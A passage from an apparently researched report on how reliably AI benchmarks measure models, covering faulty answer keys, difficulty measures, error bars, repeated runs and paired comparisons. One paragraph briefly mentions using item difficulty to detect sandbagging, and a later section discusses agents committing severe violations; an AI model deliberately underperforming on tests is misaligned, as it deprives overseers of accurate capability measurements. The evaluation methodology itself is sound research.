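According to Rabanser and colleagues, the Amazon review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which they left out of their own study. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and that stronger agents failed relatively often, then read the records of the agents' actions. They found 25 faulty tasks before learning of the Amazon review. The two lists share 20 tasks, where chance alone would produce about 12. But five of the 26 tasks that passed the Amazon review failed the second one, so the tasks that Rabanser and colleagues kept may still contain errors.

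Kirgis and colleagues found that removing 25 faulty tasks raised 13 models' average chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of the rise could have come from removing tasks that were also hard.

Removing faulty tasks also changes how well calibrated agents appear. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original test lists results for 13 agents on all 50 tasks, and HAL also publishes a table for the 26 tasks that remain. The averages are as follows.

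| Average over 13 agents | All 50 tasks | Remaining 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Consistency of success or failure | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration improved more than any other aspect of reliability. Faulty tasks can distort measured calibration. Suppose an agent handles all 50 tasks properly and states 95% confidence each time. If the answer key marks its work on the 24 faulty tasks wrong, its measured accuracy is 52%, and it appears overconfident by 43 points. With the same behavior, its accuracy on the other 26 tasks is 100%, and it is underconfident by 5 points.

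Consistency didn't improve, because a wrong answer key can reject the same work on every run. AUROC also barely changed, so these agents' confidence predicted their failures poorly even on the better tasks.

BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, has faults on a similar scale to τ-bench's. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 random BIRD tasks that found errors in 68 (34%). Of those, 47 remained after the benchmark's maintainers had published corrections.

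### Questions that people find easy

People often expect a model to make more mistakes on questions that seem harder to them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied whether models' mistakes match this expectation. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. For each subject they found a measure that matched people's sense of difficulty, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram.

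Models failed more often as questions got harder for people, but with few exceptions they made some mistakes at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. A user who had watched a model add 50-digit numbers could therefore be surprised when it failed to add 3,913 and 92.

The best models have since become much more dependable on easy questions. On Humanity's First Exam, they made fewer mistakes on a single try than the human raters did. But when *BrainBench* (2026) gave eight Claude and GPT models 100 questions meant to be trivial for people, every model got the same three wrong on every run. Nobody tested the questions on a group of people, so it isn't known how many people would also have got them wrong.

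People can find "easy" questions harder than researchers expect. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* repeated an experiment in which people had outperformed models at understanding short statements. People again did reasonably well when they could look back at the text. When the layout discouraged rereading, their accuracy fell below that of several models, and GPT-5 made no mistakes.

### Whose difficulty should count?

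*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) measures how hard people find 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, using each problem's official error rate from hundreds of thousands of students. These error rates explained 27% of the variation between problems in models' average accuracy when the models answered with little or no reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length. The points examiners had assigned to each problem explained less, at 15% and 5%. Still, students' error rates left most of the variation unexplained.

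Results from programming are similar. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small models on deliberately confusing code. The accuracy of four reasoning models correlated with people's accuracy on the same tasks (0.30 to 0.47), while other kinds of model showed almost no correlation.

Models seem to represent internally how hard a problem is for people. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that researchers could read people's difficulty ratings from a model's internal activity more easily than ratings derived from language models. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that what is hard for a model differs more from what is hard for people as the model's reasoning improves. A model's internal activity may therefore indicate that a problem is hard for people even when the model is quite likely to solve it.

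The right measure of difficulty depends on the purpose. Zhou and colleagues have a good reason to use human difficulty, because people rely on it to decide which tasks to give a model and which answers to check. If a model's failures don't follow human difficulty, users will check the wrong answers. Park and colleagues add that human difficulty is independent of the models under test, since the students took the exam before any model did.

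Difficulty for other models is more useful than difficulty for people in detecting sandbagging or a changed model. Most models find counting objects in a photograph harder than people do. If testers based difficulty on human performance, nearly every model would fail these "easy" questions and seem suspicious. IRT would rate the questions as hard and flag only a model whose answers were unusual for models of its ability.

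IRT can't detect a fault that all the models share. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discarded every question on which all their models got the same result, because such a question can't distinguish between models. This rule would have removed the three BrainBench questions that no model could answer.

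## How many runs a trustworthy score needs

A model's test score is partly luck, even when every question is sound. The tester could have picked other questions, and the model could have answered the same ones differently. Error bars show how far this luck might have moved the score. They usually come from the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

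### Differences between questions and between runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted the standard statistics to language models. For a test of n questions with K runs each,

standard error = √((Q + R/K) / n)

Q is the variance of success rates across questions. R is the variance between runs of the same question, averaged over all questions. For a question with success rate μ, the variance between runs is μ(1 − μ). Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra questions reduce both.

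Suppose a test has 200 questions. A model always answers half of them correctly and gets each of the others right 60% of the time, so it averages 80%. Every question's success rate is 20 percentage points from that average, so Q is 0.2², or 0.04. R is the average of 0 and 0.24, or 0.12.

| Runs per question | Standard error for all similar questions | Standard error for these 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
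| 1 | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 | 0 |

The last column leaves Q out of the formula because the choice of questions adds no random error if only these 200 matter. That would suit a company whose software handles exactly 200 standard requests. A hospital that wants to know how a model will handle next year's questions needs the middle column. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that testers often don't specify which one they mean, and that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

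To get the middle column from real results, a tester averages each question's scores across runs, then divides the standard deviation of those averages by √n. A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 200 questions as 2,000 independent answers. That gives 0.9 points here, which is much too small for the middle column and slightly too large for the last.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of this mistake on 99 recent programming problems, each run five times. The resulting intervals were typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99.

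### What repetition buys

In the worked case, unlimited runs halve the standard error. Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in their real data, where unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. On average, models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so they were more like model A from the first section than model B. The temperature was only 0.3, and a higher setting would probably have made repeated runs more useful.

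The best number of runs also depends on costs. If new questions were free, a tester should never repeat one. Spreading 2,000 answers over 2,000 questions would give a standard error of 0.9 points for similar questions, compared with 1.6 for ten runs of 200. But a good new question can cost far more than a run. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues derive

best K = √((R/Q) × (cost of a question / cost of a run))

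If a question costs as much as 12 runs, the best K in the worked case, where R/Q is 3, is √(3 × 12), or six. In the paper's own data, R/Q was about 0.28, so the best K at the same costs would be about two. The paper recommends starting with two or three runs per question, which is enough to estimate Q and R, and then deciding whether to pay for more runs or more questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce random variation, though it may take less compute than repeating the test. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that Q is 1/12 and R is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every success rate becomes either 0 or 100%. R falls to 0, but Q triples to 1/4. The standard error for one run stays the same, and more runs can no longer reduce it.

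A lower temperature can also change the ability under test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the agent DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of software-repair tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. When a model answers with a single token and no written reasoning, a better option is to score each question by the probability the model gives to the right answer. This removes R without repeated runs.

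### Comparing two models

Now suppose another model takes the same 200-question test. It also gets the easy half right every time, and the others right 70% of the time, so it averages 85%. The table shows the standard error of its 5-point lead.

| | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired comparison | 3.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Paired comparison | 3.4 | 1.1 |

An unpaired comparison uses only the two models' total scores. A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then computes the standard error of those differences, so any difficulty the models share cancels out. Even with pairing, the lead is about 1.5 standard errors with one run each, which could easily be luck. With ten runs each, it is about 4.5 standard errors.

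Miller also gives a formula for planning such a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × V / d²

V is the variance of the paired differences. In this example, the tester would need about 715 questions if each is run once, but only 79 if each is run ten times.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) made paired comparisons between more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that scores usually varied more between runs than between questions. For a model that scores about 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, an unpaired comparison can detect only a lead of about 11 points or more. Either pairing or averaging many runs reduces that minimum to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

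Zhou and colleagues found that repetition helped little, but they were estimating one model's score, where differences in difficulty between questions remain in full. Comparing two models on the same questions removes most of those differences, so run-to-run variation makes up more of what is left. Repeated runs are therefore most useful for deciding between two similar models. Their value also depends on temperature. On one programming benchmark, Wang found that most of the variation came from differences between questions at a temperature of 0.2, and from differences between runs at 0.8.

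Small leads on leaderboards often don't show that one model is better. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models and compared neighbors with a paired method. Even with five runs per problem, they couldn't reliably tell the models apart in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs. Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who see only the totals. With one run each, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is their accuracy and n is the number of questions. On a 500-question benchmark where both score about 75%, a lead of less than about 4 points (two standard errors) could be chance.

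Agents show how much one run can mislead. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two software setups, at two temperatures, ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran each version once could therefore report a 3-point improvement without having improved anything. At the median level of variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true gain takes this many runs per agent:

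| True gain | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |

These figures account only for random variation between runs. Thirty-six runs could establish a 1-point lead on those 500 tasks, but that lead might not hold on other software.

### Related questions and small tests

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. If 200 questions came in groups of four and a model always got a whole group right or wrong, the test would be only as informative as 50 questions, and the true standard error would be twice what the formulas give.

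Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how similar results are within each group of related questions. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Small tests cause a different problem. Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) to assume that average scores follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation for tests with thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the approximation fails below a few hundred. In their simulations of 100-question tests, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

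The usual 95% interval clearly fails on a 20-question test. If a model gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which implies that the model could never get a question wrong.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval instead. The tester starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the results. After S right answers out of N, the plausible accuracies follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions:

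Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

For 20 right answers out of 20, the middle 95% of this curve runs from about 84% to 99.9%. The Wilson interval, an older method, gives almost the same lower limit without a starting assumption. The simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same even spread it assumes, but the Wilson interval also did well. Either is a good choice for a simple percentage. The Bayesian method is easier to extend to tests with related questions, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also fail on such tests when they are small.

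Their disagreement with Miller is therefore about small samples, and a tester with thousands of independent questions can use either approach. NIST suggests a third, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates models' abilities and questions' difficulties together, much as IRT does. On results from 22 models, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions. It also revealed differences between two sets of tasks on which models averaged about 83%. Models were more consistent from run to run on word problems about tables than on logic problems, but their success on the word problems varied more from question to question.

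### What developers publish

Some developers now publish repeated runs and error bars. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives the average and standard deviation of three runs for each of its models on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The least stable benchmark had only 100 questions and an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. These figures measure only run-to-run variation, not how much scores would vary on new questions.

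According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 averages scores over five runs unless it states otherwise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one small drop in factual accuracy as within error bars. It generally takes scores for other developers' models from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards. Published totals don't allow a paired comparison, and the developers may have run the tests differently.

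Even a rough error bar helps a reader decide which differences to take seriously. Vellum, a software company, reports that Anthropic gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a gap of more than four standard errors of the difference. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 29.0% to 22.4%, but without pairing the two models' results task by task, that gap is less than 1.4 standard errors, too little to rank them.

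Two developers' reports can't establish what is normal across the industry. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Publishing each model's result on every question and run would be the most useful addition, because other people could then compute whichever standard error they need. Wang asks leaderboards to do this.

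### What to report for a given use

The right figures depend on whether a person checks the model's work before it takes effect, and an unattended agent has no one to catch its errors. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because people check their work.

| What to report | Reviewed assistant | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, with an interval | How much work the reviewer will have to correct | How many tasks will fail on average |
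| Success on every run | Less important, because the reviewer can ask again | Essential, because nobody will catch the bad run |
| Results under paraphrase | Less important, because the user can reword a request | Essential, because customers choose the words |
| Calibration and confidence discrimination | Which answers to check first | When the agent should stop and ask a person |
| Worst cases | Errors a reviewer might overlook | Damage the agent could do before anyone notices |

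The model in the worked case averages 80%, but its chance of succeeding on all five runs of a question averages only 54%. A company might use the model to draft replies because of its 80% average, but the lower figure is a reason not to let it send them itself.

Worst cases need separate treatment because averages hide them. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the other 1%.

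Their separate safety score multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. But an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks gets the same score as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a customer database should therefore also see a list of its worst violations. If the list is empty, they need the upper bound on rare misconduct described earlier.

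### Precision about the wrong thing

Cost is the obvious argument against more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeated agent tests are a burden for academic groups like their own, but consider the expense worthwhile. Some results need no repetition. Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem.

A more serious objection is that repetition can make a misleading score look trustworthy. For example, running τ-bench's original airline tasks a hundred more times would have given a very precise estimate of how often an agent matched an answer key that contained errors.

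An interval reflects only what the tester varied or sampled. If every run uses the same wording and inference software, the interval leaves out the effects of both, which earlier sections showed can be large. A tester planning ten runs per question could instead run five wordings twice each. This takes about the same amount of computing once someone has written and checked the paraphrases, and also shows how much the score depends on wording.
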